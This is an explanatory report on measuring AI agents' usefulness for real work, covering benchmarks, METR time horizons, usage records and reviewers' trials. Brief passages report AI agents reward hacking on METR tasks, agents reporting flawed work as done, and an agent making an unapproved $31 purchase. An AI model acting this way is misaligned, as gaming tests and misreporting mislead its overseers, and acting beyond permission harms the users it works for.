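An employer can also give the models some of its own work and hold them to the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI did this in November 2026, when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. None of them met that standard, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of general capability.

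Epoch knows what its work is for and would have to use the results, so its verdict is closer to the ordinary meaning of "can do the job" than any of the benchmark scores. But Epoch is a single research organisation, and an insurance office or an animation studio might reach a different verdict. A model could also fall short of an employee's standard and still save the employee several hours a week.

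The result is consistent with the score of 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, since a freelancer whose clients rejected 59 of every 100 projects would soon lose those clients.

### From a score to a job

Brand and Burnham (2026), also at Epoch, had already argued in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the projects in the Remote Labor Index are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that an agent could take over a profession. They still expected that models with higher scores would generally be more useful.

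The selection of projects is part of the problem. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs a team, such as project management, and work whose results take months to appear, such as raising a website's search ranking. Tutoring is missing because it consists of talking to the client. A freelance designer may well spend a third of her week on activities that no project in the index includes.

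Selection also makes the test harder for the agent in one way, because freelancers presumably sold the researchers work they were proud of, and the researchers discarded weak samples. The human score is 100 percent by definition, because each professional is compared only with herself. Nobody has given the same briefs to a second group of freelancers. Some of them would surely fail too, as people did on more than a quarter of the original OSWorld tasks. If a second freelancer matched the first on 80 percent of projects, Fable 5.2's 41.3 percent would be about half the human level.

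The lack of dialogue with a client can also help or hurt an agent. The freelancers supplied each project's original brief and input files, and the researchers asked them for clarifications or missing material when needed. The agent may therefore start with information that a person would have needed several emails to get. In an ordinary job, the client for the bathroom might mention only after seeing the first drawing that the door has to open outwards. An agent that is good at drawing but bad at asking questions would look better in the index than in that job.

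However, the professional's version may already include corrections that the client asked for, while the agent gets only one attempt. Some of the rejected projects probably needed just one round of comments. A tester could check this by having a judge write a short reply to each rejected project, as a client would, and counting how many the agent then fixes. The critic in the Center's set-up gives similar feedback, but its only information about the job is the brief.

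Cost could change the conclusion too. Suppose a client has 100 projects that would each cost $200 from a freelancer. She tries an agent on all of them at $50 per attempt, and it succeeds on 40. She pays $5,000 for the agent and $12,000 for freelancers to do the other 60. The total is $17,000, which is 15 percent less than the $20,000 she would have paid freelancers for all 100.

The index's own measure of savings, "autoflation", would give 30 percent for the same example. For each project, it takes the lower of the freelancer's price and the cost of a successful agent, and ignores what the client spent on failed attempts. That is the right figure for a client who knows in advance which projects the agent can do. Fable 5 had a $150 limit. If an agent used that whole budget on a $200 project, a client who tried it before hiring a freelancer would need it to succeed 75 percent of the time to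 break even.

She also has to check the work, and she can't easily predict where the agent will fail. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates did not fall as projects took people longer. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they couldn't reliably transcribe a piece of music. A single automation rate doesn't show these differences. A podcast producer and an architect could both see a rate of 41 percent, even if the agent can do most of one person's projects and almost none of the other's. Separate results for each category would be much more useful to them.

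Finally, a judge and a client might disagree about whether work is acceptable. Judges see the professional's version next to the agent's, which makes faults easier to spot. A client who saw only the agent's ring design might be happy with it until a jeweller had trouble making the ring. She also knows things the judge doesn't, such as how her ring fits or what her partner likes, and she can refuse to pay.

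Clients can also be more lenient than the index, which measures whether the agent's work is as good as something a client bought for, say, $200. If the agent charged $20, many people would accept a slightly worse video, and a small business that could never afford an animator might be glad to have any video at all. The automation rate counts that video as a failure. A better test of whether clients would accept the work would be to sell it to them, tell them how it was made, and record how many pay, ask for changes or come back with another project.

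## How long an agent works alone: METR's task horizon and Anthropic's usage records

On the Remote Labor Index, agents did no worse on projects that had taken the freelancer longer, but in software, models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, uses this pattern to express a model's ability as a length of time. A model's task horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. In early 2026, Anthropic studied its records of Claude Code and found that only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes. Only Anthropic's figure measures how long an agent ran, though readers can easily take both for the time an agent can work alone.

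### How METR measures the horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025). The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three engineers need 2, 4 and 8 hours, it counts the task as four hours long. For tasks without reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

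Each model tries every task six times, in a harness that METR has chosen and adjusted for it. METR's staff review suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0, to the successes and failures. If t is the human time for a task, the model's chance of success is

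p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

METR chooses h and b to match the results as closely as possible. At t = h the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon, and b determines how quickly it falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds as going from 10 hours to 20.

Suppose a model passes 94 percent of 15-minute tasks, 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. A curve with h = 4 hours and b = 1 fits these results. The 50 percent horizon is therefore four hours and the 80 percent horizon is one hour. In general, the 80 percent horizon is h / 4^(1/b).

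For real models the difference is often larger. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reported a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about an hour and a half for the best public models of early 2026. The first is about eight times the second, which corresponds to b = 2/3. Extending the same curve to 99 percent gives a horizon of 44 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But a company that wants an agent to work unchecked needs close to 99 percent reliability, so a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours is not a good reason to give the agent 12-hour jobs.

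The 50 percent success rate is also an average over tasks of varying difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The estimates and their intervals

In January 2026, METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Soon after joining METR, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The large overlap between the intervals doesn't mean the models are equally good, because both tried many of the same tasks, and an unrepresentative selection would probably move both estimates in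 the same direction.

METR's 80 percent horizon is more precise than its 50 percent horizon. For the best public models of early 2026, the interval for the 80 percent horizon runs from 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes, a factor of about three, while the interval for the 50 percent horizon runs from 5 to 61 hours, a factor of 12. METR has many tasks around an hour and a half long and few around 12 hours.

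METR's time horizons depend on its estimates of how long the tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in those estimates. METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed, and including them raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If METR's professionals as a group were faster or slower than typical experts by as much as they usually differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The time it takes the best horizon to double changed by less than 10 percent in every recalculation. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of what any one model can do.

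Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

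*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* concludes that METR's 80 percent horizons are too long by about a factor of ten, which would cut a horizon of an hour and a half to nine minutes. Its reasoning is that METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but a customer's next task may be harder or easier. An unusually easy task can raise an 80 percent chance of success only to 100 percent, while an unusually hard one can lower it to almost nothing.

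### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, the newest models were passing most of METR's tasks. The original suite consisted mostly of tasks that took people eight hours or less, as METR acknowledged in its February progress report. In January, METR had released a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The larger suite still had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

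If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent lies beyond the data. The estimate then depends on the shape of the fitted curve, and small decisions about the fit matter a lot. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had raised the horizons of recent models. Some fell by up to 20 percent, while those of older models changed less. Reward hacking is also a problem on the few long tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes.

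In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. At that point it had no estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The newest Google model on the page was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has since been replaced, and the update log listed no Microsoft model.

METR moved to a harder task suite in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and have no uncertainty interval, but they fit the earlier ones fairly well, since a rise from 12 hours in February to 40 in September would mean a doubling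 about every four months. If the human times for the new tasks are off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 in either direction, a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

The November update also includes tasks that a program can't easily check. In one, models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A buyer therefore can't infer much from a one-week horizon in software about a week of work whose main difficulty is deciding what is worth doing.

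### Anthropic's records of Claude Code

METR's agents work in a test environment without anyone to ask. To see how much people leave agents alone in practice, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first was a random sample of roughly a million tool calls from the service developers use to build their own products on Claude. Anthropic couldn't link these calls into sessions, so it studied each one separately. The second set came from Claude Code, where Anthropic could follow a session from start to finish. Some of the Claude Code analyses used 500,000 sessions.

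For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers did not read the conversations. Claude classified each record, for example by how complex the task was and whether a person was involved, and grouped similar records. Anthropic discarded groups with too few customers or calls. It could check the classifications only against internal data, and found that Claude sometimes labeled records as involving a person when none was involved.

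The study measures how long each turn lasts. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell slightly. A programmer who starts 50 turns a day would see one that long about once a month.

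In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that users spent an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. Most of them evidently fill that time with a long series of small requests, each handled in a short turn.

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but the user can turn on automatic approval. New and experienced users supervise it differently:

| | New users | Experienced users |
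|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action beforehand and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February must have averaged about five a day. They may have been professional programmers who would have used automatic approval from the start. Following the same people over time would show how much their habits changed.

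Claude also stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping (35 percent of stops) was to offer a choice between approaches. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent of interruptions).

The study's best evidence that Claude needed less help comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it less likely that staff were simply paying less attention. However, Claude judged which sessions succeeded, and the success rate covers only the hardest tasks, while the intervention average covers all sessions. That average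 could have fallen because staff gave Claude more small jobs, even if hard tasks needed as much help as before. Anthropic's employees also know the tool unusually well, so other companies may not see the same numbers.

### Why five hours and 45 minutes don't conflict

The five hours for Opus 4.5 refer to how long a person would need for a test task, whereas the 45 minutes refer to how long Claude works without stopping in actual use. Suppose a programmer would need five hours to write a tool that converts old customer records, and Claude writes it in 40 minutes without stopping. METR would count this as success on a five-hour task, and Anthropic's records would show a 40-minute turn. If Claude instead stopped twice to ask which date format to use, the records might show turns of 10, 15 and 15 minutes for the same tool.

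METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At six or seven times human speed, an agent would take about 45 minutes to do a task that takes a person five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code may therefore involve tasks close to the limit METR estimates for Opus 4.5, though nobody has timed people on those tasks.

Anthropic warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, but still takes them together as a sign of a "deployment overhang", meaning that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The gap between five hours and 45 minutes is weak evidence for this, because a difference in speed could explain all of it. A 50 percent chance of success is also a good reason not to leave an agent alone with a five-hour task, particularly when a failed attempt can damage a working program.

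Anthropic's other, better argument is that the longest turns grew gradually instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users were giving more freedom to models they already had. But Anthropic was also improving Claude Code at the same time, and users may have been bringing it larger projects. The steady rise shows that the model wasn't the only cause, but not how much more freedom users could safely have given the model.

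### What running time and approvals measure

Neither study tests OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT Work can stay with a project for hours. A long running time can also mean that an agent is slower, not more autonomous. In Artificial Analysis's office test, Claude Opus 5.5 ran five times as long as GPT-6 Astra and got the same score.

Speed also varies within one model, since Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 4.6 that writes text 2.5 times as quickly. If writing took up the whole of a 45-minute turn, fast mode would do the same work in 18 minutes. In 17 percent of interruptions, users stepped in because Claude was slow, had got stuck or was doing too much.

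Turns can also be short because the agent behaves well. An agent that stops after three minutes to ask about an ambiguous instruction has a shorter turn than one that guesses and spends an hour on the wrong task.

The number of approvals is just as ambiguous. One user might approve 40 actions in two minutes, while another turns on automatic approval, watches the work and stops Claude once when it opens the wrong file. Counting approvals makes the first user look much more involved, but the second is probably the better supervisor. The second user's agent would get a higher grade on the L1 to L5 scale, but so would the agent of someone who turned on automatic approval and didn't watch.

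The rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 percent suggests that many experienced users are still watching. But users who have turned off approvals have few ways to stop Claude except by interrupting it, so interruptions would rise somewhat even if they watched less closely than before. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks that need more correction. To tell trust from carelessness, Anthropic would have to know how many of Claude's mistakes users caught and how many they missed, but its records cover only the times when somebody stepped in.

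The consequences of an action also matter. In the developer records, Claude classified 73 percent of tool calls as having a person involved in some way and only 0.8 percent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is about 8,000 irreversible actions in a sample of about a million. A user could review only those actions and lose little, but a count of approvals would show only that they had nearly disappeared.

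In the same records, Claude identified human involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. That explanation is reasonable, but it means people supervise least closely the tasks where mistakes are probably hardest to find afterwards.

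### Data from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's internal data on how its researchers use coding agents are the closest published match to Anthropic's usage records. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) gives a figure of 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. At eight hours per workday, that is about 25 hours of agent running time, which a researcher could reach by running four agents for a little over six hours each. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agents do three days' work for each day by a human researcher, but OpenAI measured how long they ran, so an agent that spent the whole day on a failed experiment would count in full.

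OpenAI also used an AI classifier to sort tasks by how long they would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic instead reports the average number of interventions per session, and converting one figure into the other requires knowing how the interventions were spread across sessions.

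In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post (2026) examined where agents still did poorly. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

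The 46 percent is far below what METR's latest horizon would suggest. If Astra has a horizon of 40 hours and its curve has the same slope as in the 12-hour example, it should complete about 85 percent of three-hour tasks. OpenAI's researchers may have used other models for part of the period, and the 46 percent excludes tasks that succeeded only with help. The researchers also know their own systems, while METR compares its professionals to new hires or freelancers, who may need a whole day for something an experienced colleague does in three hours. But the difference probably also reflects how messy real work is, since METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result.

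In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison for Google. He compares OpenAI's and Google's internal results with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. Google's results come from the document published with Gemini 4 Argon. His ratios imply 80 percent horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The extrapolated horizons for the same models are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

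Naam is right to want data from real work, but these ratios probably exaggerate how much METR's test differs from it. He estimated the METR horizons, which METR had not measured, from Epoch AI's index of general capability. Some requests at work are also impossible or depend on information that nobody has. If 15 percent of requests were like that, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. A skilled employee might not have a long 80 percent horizon on that mix of requests either.

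The 12- and 9-minute figures also don't show that OpenAI's agents are better than Google's, because the two companies' employees gave their agents different tasks and each company decided for itself what counted as success. Anthropic has let METR, an outside organization, see more recent internal evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of what METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers.

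None of these studies covers Copilot. The usage records that Microsoft gave the National Advertising Division concerned file limits, not how long an agent works or how often people step in. Even if Microsoft published turn lengths for Copilot Cowork, they wouldn't be enough to rank it against the others. Copilot Cowork prepares documents in the background, while Claude Code often answers a programmer who is waiting, so Claude Code's turns could be much shorter even if it needed no more help.

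## How reviewers test the assistants

Usage records and benchmarks barely cover Copilot's office agents, but reviewers can test any product on sale. They use their own accounts, give the assistant work they understand and find out what it is like to use. Published reviews include journalists' trials on a few tasks, recommendations by experienced users, and rankings based on a checklist of features. Few test enough tasks to rank the assistants, but the better ones include details that a success rate leaves out.

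### Three errands in three browsers

For Consumer Reports' *Should You Use an AI Browser Like ChatGPT Atlas?*, the reporter Nicholas De Leon spent several days with ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Copilot Mode in Microsoft Edge. OpenAI has since shut Atlas down, so the results are out of date, but the trial illustrates the method well. De Leon asked each browser to book a table for two at a Mexican restaurant in Tucson, to compare two laptops on price, battery life and ports, and to summarise the last five emails in a Gmail account he created for the test.

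| Task | ChatGPT Atlas | Perplexity Comet | Edge's Copilot Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book a table | About 90 seconds | Nearly 3 minutes, after first searching in the Caribbean | Got stuck on the first try; took over 2 minutes on the second |
| Compare laptops | 2 minutes 5 seconds, accurate | Two tries of 1.5 to 2 minutes; unsure of its own data | 6.5 minutes, after first giving only a general comparison |
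| Summarise emails | About 2.5 minutes, accurate | About 40 seconds, accurate | About 1 minute, accurate |

De Leon gave no scores and set no fixed number of tries. He concluded that most people could wait. Booking through a restaurant app on his phone was just as easy as using any of the agents and arguably faster, and he often had to troubleshoot or double-check the agents' work.

The email task best shows what a reviewer can add. All three summaries were accurate, so a benchmark that checked only the summaries would have found no difference. But Atlas had De Leon log in and then clicked through his inbox, Comet asked for an ongoing connection to the account, and Copilot Mode asked for one-time permission to read a single open tab. He thought Copilot Mode's approach was a reasonable balance. On the laptop task, however, he was annoyed when it asked for permission just to browse Samsung's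 website. Only the email request protected private information, a difference that a count of permission requests would not show.

Reviewers also notice when an assistant should have asked for permission and didn't. AARP reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's Operator spent $31 on a dozen eggs while Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler was testing it. A grading program that checked only whether eggs had been ordered would have counted this as a success.

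### Whether the help was worth having

Agents that work in the background are harder to review, because much of what they do is work nobody specified. In *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, Radochia (2026) gave the same jobs to a ChatGPT dot and to Muse, Meta's rival agent. Each searched eBay for old technology, looked through his email for anything important he had missed, and planned a drive to Florida with hotels along the way. The dot handled eBay and email just as well as Muse and made a decent plan for the trip. Radochia also found it more versatile, partly because it could work with his Codex projects.

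He kept Muse anyway because it was easier to set up and free. Dots then required a subscription costing at least $100 a month, which he admitted "absolutely skews my view". Less than three weeks later, OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers, who pay $20 a month. His observations about the work are still useful, but his verdict is partly based on an outdated price.

Muse found several emails that Radochia had overlooked. In *How I'm Using AI Agents*, Caplan (2026), who was testing a dozen agents including Dots, reports that his agents found an important contract he had missed. Finding such things may be worth more to a customer than a tidy spreadsheet, and most benchmarks don't measure it because their tasks have to be set in advance. But a reviewer sees only what the agent caught, not what it missed. Radochia could have counted both by reading a week of his own email afterwards. Muse's recommendations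 also led him to spend a few dollars on eBay, and he wasn't sure that this was a good thing.

Presentation also affects reviewers' preferences. TechRadar gave Claude Sonnet 5 and ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 the same request for places to visit and got similar results. The reviewer preferred Claude's, which came with an interactive map. Claude also listed what it had completed, what a person still had to do and which assumptions it had made. The map is a matter of taste, but the list could save the user a good deal of checking, especially since agents often report flawed work as done.

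Few reviewers record how long a person spends correcting the result, though it is easy to do. An exception is TWiT's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026), which summarises a test by the podcast host Mikah Sargent. The site labels the summary as AI-generated and human-reviewed. Sargent tested the assistants' research modes rather than their agent modes. He asked each about replacing the heating in a Sacramento home with a heat pump, including rebates and tax credits, and checked the answers against official information. He also asked ChatGPT's ordinary web search the same question as a control.

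| Tool | Time | Sources | Accuracy | Clean-up needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary search | 2.5 minutes | 12 | Correct on rebates and tax credits | Minimal |
| ChatGPT, deep research | 4 minutes | 7 | Wrong about the tax credit | Extensive |
| Claude | 5 minutes | 50 | Generally correct | Moderate |
| Perplexity | 6 minutes | 17 | Precise and up to date | Light |
| Gemini | 7 minutes | 40 | Lacked current official information | Heavy |

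Ordinary search was the fastest and needed the least correction. Including it as a control let viewers see that they didn't need a research mode for this question, as well as which mode did best. But the test used only one question, and deep research might well get the next tax credit right, so the order of the five rows is weak evidence about the products.

### How little five tasks can show

Suppose a reviewer gives an agent five tasks and it completes four. If the tasks are a random sample of the work she cares about, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the agent's true success rate. For n tasks and an observed success rate p, the 95 percent interval is

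(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

If an agent completes four of five tasks, the 95 percent Wilson confidence interval for its success rate runs from 38 to 96 percent, so it may fail on most such tasks or on almost none. A rival that completes three of the five gets an interval from 23 to 88 percent, which covers most of the same range.

| Result | Success rate | 95 percent interval |
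|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| 4 of 5 | 80% | 38% to 96% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

A one-task lead is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better. If two agents each had an independent 70 percent chance of success on every task, one would still finish ahead in 73 percent of five-task reviews, and would lead by at least two tasks in 30 percent of all such reviews. A reviewer would need roughly 80 tasks per agent to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 60 and 80 percent, and journalists are unlikely to run that many for one article.

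The interval also accounts only for chance, not for how the tasks were chosen. De Leon chose errands that he thought an ordinary person might want done, and another reviewer could have chosen expense claims. Repeating each of the five tasks ten times wouldn't solve this problem, because the 50 results would still cover only five kinds of work.

A small trial is much more useful for finding a fault than for measuring how common it is. One unwanted purchase proves that an agent can buy something unexpectedly, and a customer may want to change her settings before anyone knows how often this happens.

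### Mollick's recommendations

An expert who uses the assistants every day has seen them attempt far more than five tasks, although he may not have kept a record. In the July 2026 edition of the guide on his blog, One Useful Thing, Ethan Mollick recommended ChatGPT or Claude to most people who want an AI to do real work. He seems to have no financial reason to prefer either, since Eric Topol notes in his introduction to *Ethan Mollick on AI*, a recorded conversation, that no AI company funds Mollick (Topol and Mollick, 2026).

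Mollick asked both ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork to find the details of a seminar in his Gmail, prepare a presentation and demonstrations for it, and answer any outstanding messages on the topic. The seminar was on "Monday the 21st", and both worked out that the next such Monday was in September. After about ten minutes, each had produced teaching materials and written to a colleague. Mollick estimated that a person would have needed a couple of hours.

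Claude left its email as a draft, while ChatGPT sent one. Mollick blamed himself for the difference, because he had earlier given ChatGPT permission to send email and had told Claude to ask first. A reader who saw only the results could easily have concluded that ChatGPT was more autonomous or more reckless. Few benchmarks would reveal the effect of such settings, because testers normally give every agent the same permissions.

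He also wrote that he wouldn't use the presentation, so the agents' couple of hours' worth of work didn't save him that much time. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex spent 30 minutes checking the text of his new book and followed up 195 references. He found no errors in its notes but rejected many as too nitpicky. The notes might well have scored full marks for accuracy on a benchmark, but how much time they saved him depends on how long he spent sorting them.

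Mollick left Gemini out because, he wrote, Google had no leading model and "nothing close to Codex and Code". Willison's comment on the guide mentioned only the second reason. Mollick still recommended Google's tools for research with many sources and for video. In his view, Copilot is okay for office documents but "lags badly" as an agent, though the guide describes no test of Copilot.

Mollick's list of posts shows no newer edition of the guide up to 20 October. That day he published *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (Mollick, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 did the research and made the charts for it from a couple of sentences of suggestions. He was evidently still using Claude for real work, but he wasn't comparing it with anything else.

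Since July, Gemini 4 Carbon has passed more tasks than Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra on *Agents' Last Exam*, and Gemini 4 Neon has come second on Artificial Analysis's coding index when run in Google's own harness. These results weaken both of Mollick's reasons, at least for coding and technical work. Neither result involved Gemini Spark or Google's office agents, so he may still be right about those. He warned in the guide that his advice on Gemini could change quickly, so it may be out of date for a customer choosing in December.

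Another weakness of an expert's judgement is that nobody can check it by repeating his experience. Mollick can weigh hundreds of small impressions that would not fit in a table. But he has learned how to phrase requests and when to interrupt, so a beginner may get worse results from the same product. Guides like his are most useful for deciding which two products to try first.

### Decodo's ranking of 45 agents

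Reviewers can cover many more products with a checklist than by using each one for a week. In August 2026 the company Decodo ranked 45 agents on ten functions, with up to two points for each. *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, tied for first with Amazon's Nova Act at 18 points out of 20. ChatGPT Desktop and the Fellou browser each got 17. Hale reports that the ChatGPT Chrome Extension got only 14, so ChatGPT was one or four points behind Claude, depending on which ChatGPT product a customer installed.

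The ranking is mostly a review of documentation. Decodo first scored how clearly each company documented each function in its help pages, price lists and release notes. It then tested selected claims in real workflows and recorded crashes, timeouts and unfinished tasks. In an article for The Next Web, Decodo says it tested "a handful of the boldest claims", most of which didn't hold up. The agent with the best documentation score got stuck on complex page layouts and couldn't get past a simple CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors. Another agent completed two of ten real tasks.

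Neither account makes clear whether a failed test lowered an agent's score. If failures didn't count, an agent could score well for functions that don't work. If they did, the few agents that Decodo tested were at a disadvantage against those whose claimed functions it accepted without testing. Two successes in ten also give a 95 percent Wilson interval of 6 to 51 percent. The agent was clearly not dependable, but it might complete about half of such tasks or hardly any.

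The total combines functions that have little to do with each other. An agent earns points for running in the background, which makes it more autonomous, and also for asking before an irreversible action, which makes it less autonomous. All ten functions have the same weight, though few customers would value them equally. Claude for Chrome's total is one point higher than ChatGPT Desktop's, but ChatGPT Desktop was one of only six agents with full marks for purchases and other transactions, and Claude for Chrome wasn't. If a customer who mainly wanted to buy things counted transactions twice, ChatGPT Desktop would at least tie, so the one-point lead is not a good reason to choose Claude for Chrome.

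Some of the published counts are also hard to reconcile. Lagonsin reports that ten agents had a documented confirmation step before irreversible actions. But he says that 51 percent of the 35 agents with multi-step tasks had no such step documented, which leaves about 17 that did. Perhaps ten got full marks and the others partial credit. He names two agents, Nova Act and ChatGPT Desktop, for which both a working purchase and a pause for approval were documented, while Decodo's article reports three, all from Amazon or OpenAI.

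Decodo sells proxies, which route web traffic through other computers, and tools for collecting data from websites automatically. In an article in The Next Web, published through a programme that charges contributors, it argues that many agents fail because they can't reach or read a page, not because they reason badly. Decodo's products address that problem, so it has a reason to emphasise failures of access, but no obvious reason to put Claude ahead of ChatGPT. Its argument about access may still be right, since website defences were also a common cause of failure on ClawBench.

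The checklist still helps narrow the choice. Seventeen of the 45 agents could run without an active session, and seven of those had no documented confirmation step before irreversible actions. A company could ask the makers of those seven about approvals before starting a trial.

### A minimal protocol for reviewers

A reviewer with about a week could compare two products, such as ChatGPT Work and Copilot Cowork, much more informatively than most published trials do. The procedure needs no special software:

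1. Before opening either product, choose ten tasks from recent work, including a few awkward ones. Write down what each finished result must contain.
2. Record the date, subscription, model, settings, device and connected accounts. Give both products the same permissions, and use test accounts for anything that sends, spends or deletes.
3. Time the set-up separately, including any settings that the product needed but didn't mention.
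4. Give both products the same instruction. Answer their questions from a prepared sheet, then allow one round of corrections. Record the result both before and after it.
5. Measure the total time and the minutes of the reviewer's own attention, and time the usual way of doing the task. Note every permission request and whether it was welcome.
6. Check the result where it was supposed to end up, such as the sent folder or the expense site. If possible, have a colleague grade it without knowing which product did the work.
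7. Repeat every task on another day, and report the two tries separately.
8. For each task, write down whether the help was worth having. Publish all ten tasks, including the dull ones.

This comes to 40 runs. At 15 minutes of attention each, they would take ten hours, plus time for set-up and for doing the tasks the usual way. Recording attention separately from total time matters because the user may be able to do something else during a ten-minute wait, but a product that needs an answer every two minutes keeps her at the desk.

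If ChatGPT Work completes eight of the ten tasks on the first try and Copilot Cowork completes six, the 95 percent confidence intervals are 49 to 94 percent and 31 to 83 percent. These overlap widely, so the reviewer shouldn't name a winner on completion. If both products really had a 70 percent chance on every task, one would lead by four or more tasks about 8 percent of the time and by five or more about 3 percent of the time, so a lead of five would be reasonable grounds for naming a winner.

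She may be able to conclude more from how much of her own time each product took. If Copilot Cowork needed less of her attention on nine of the ten tasks, chance would be a poor explanation, because two equally demanding products would split the tasks at least that unevenly only about 2 percent of the time.
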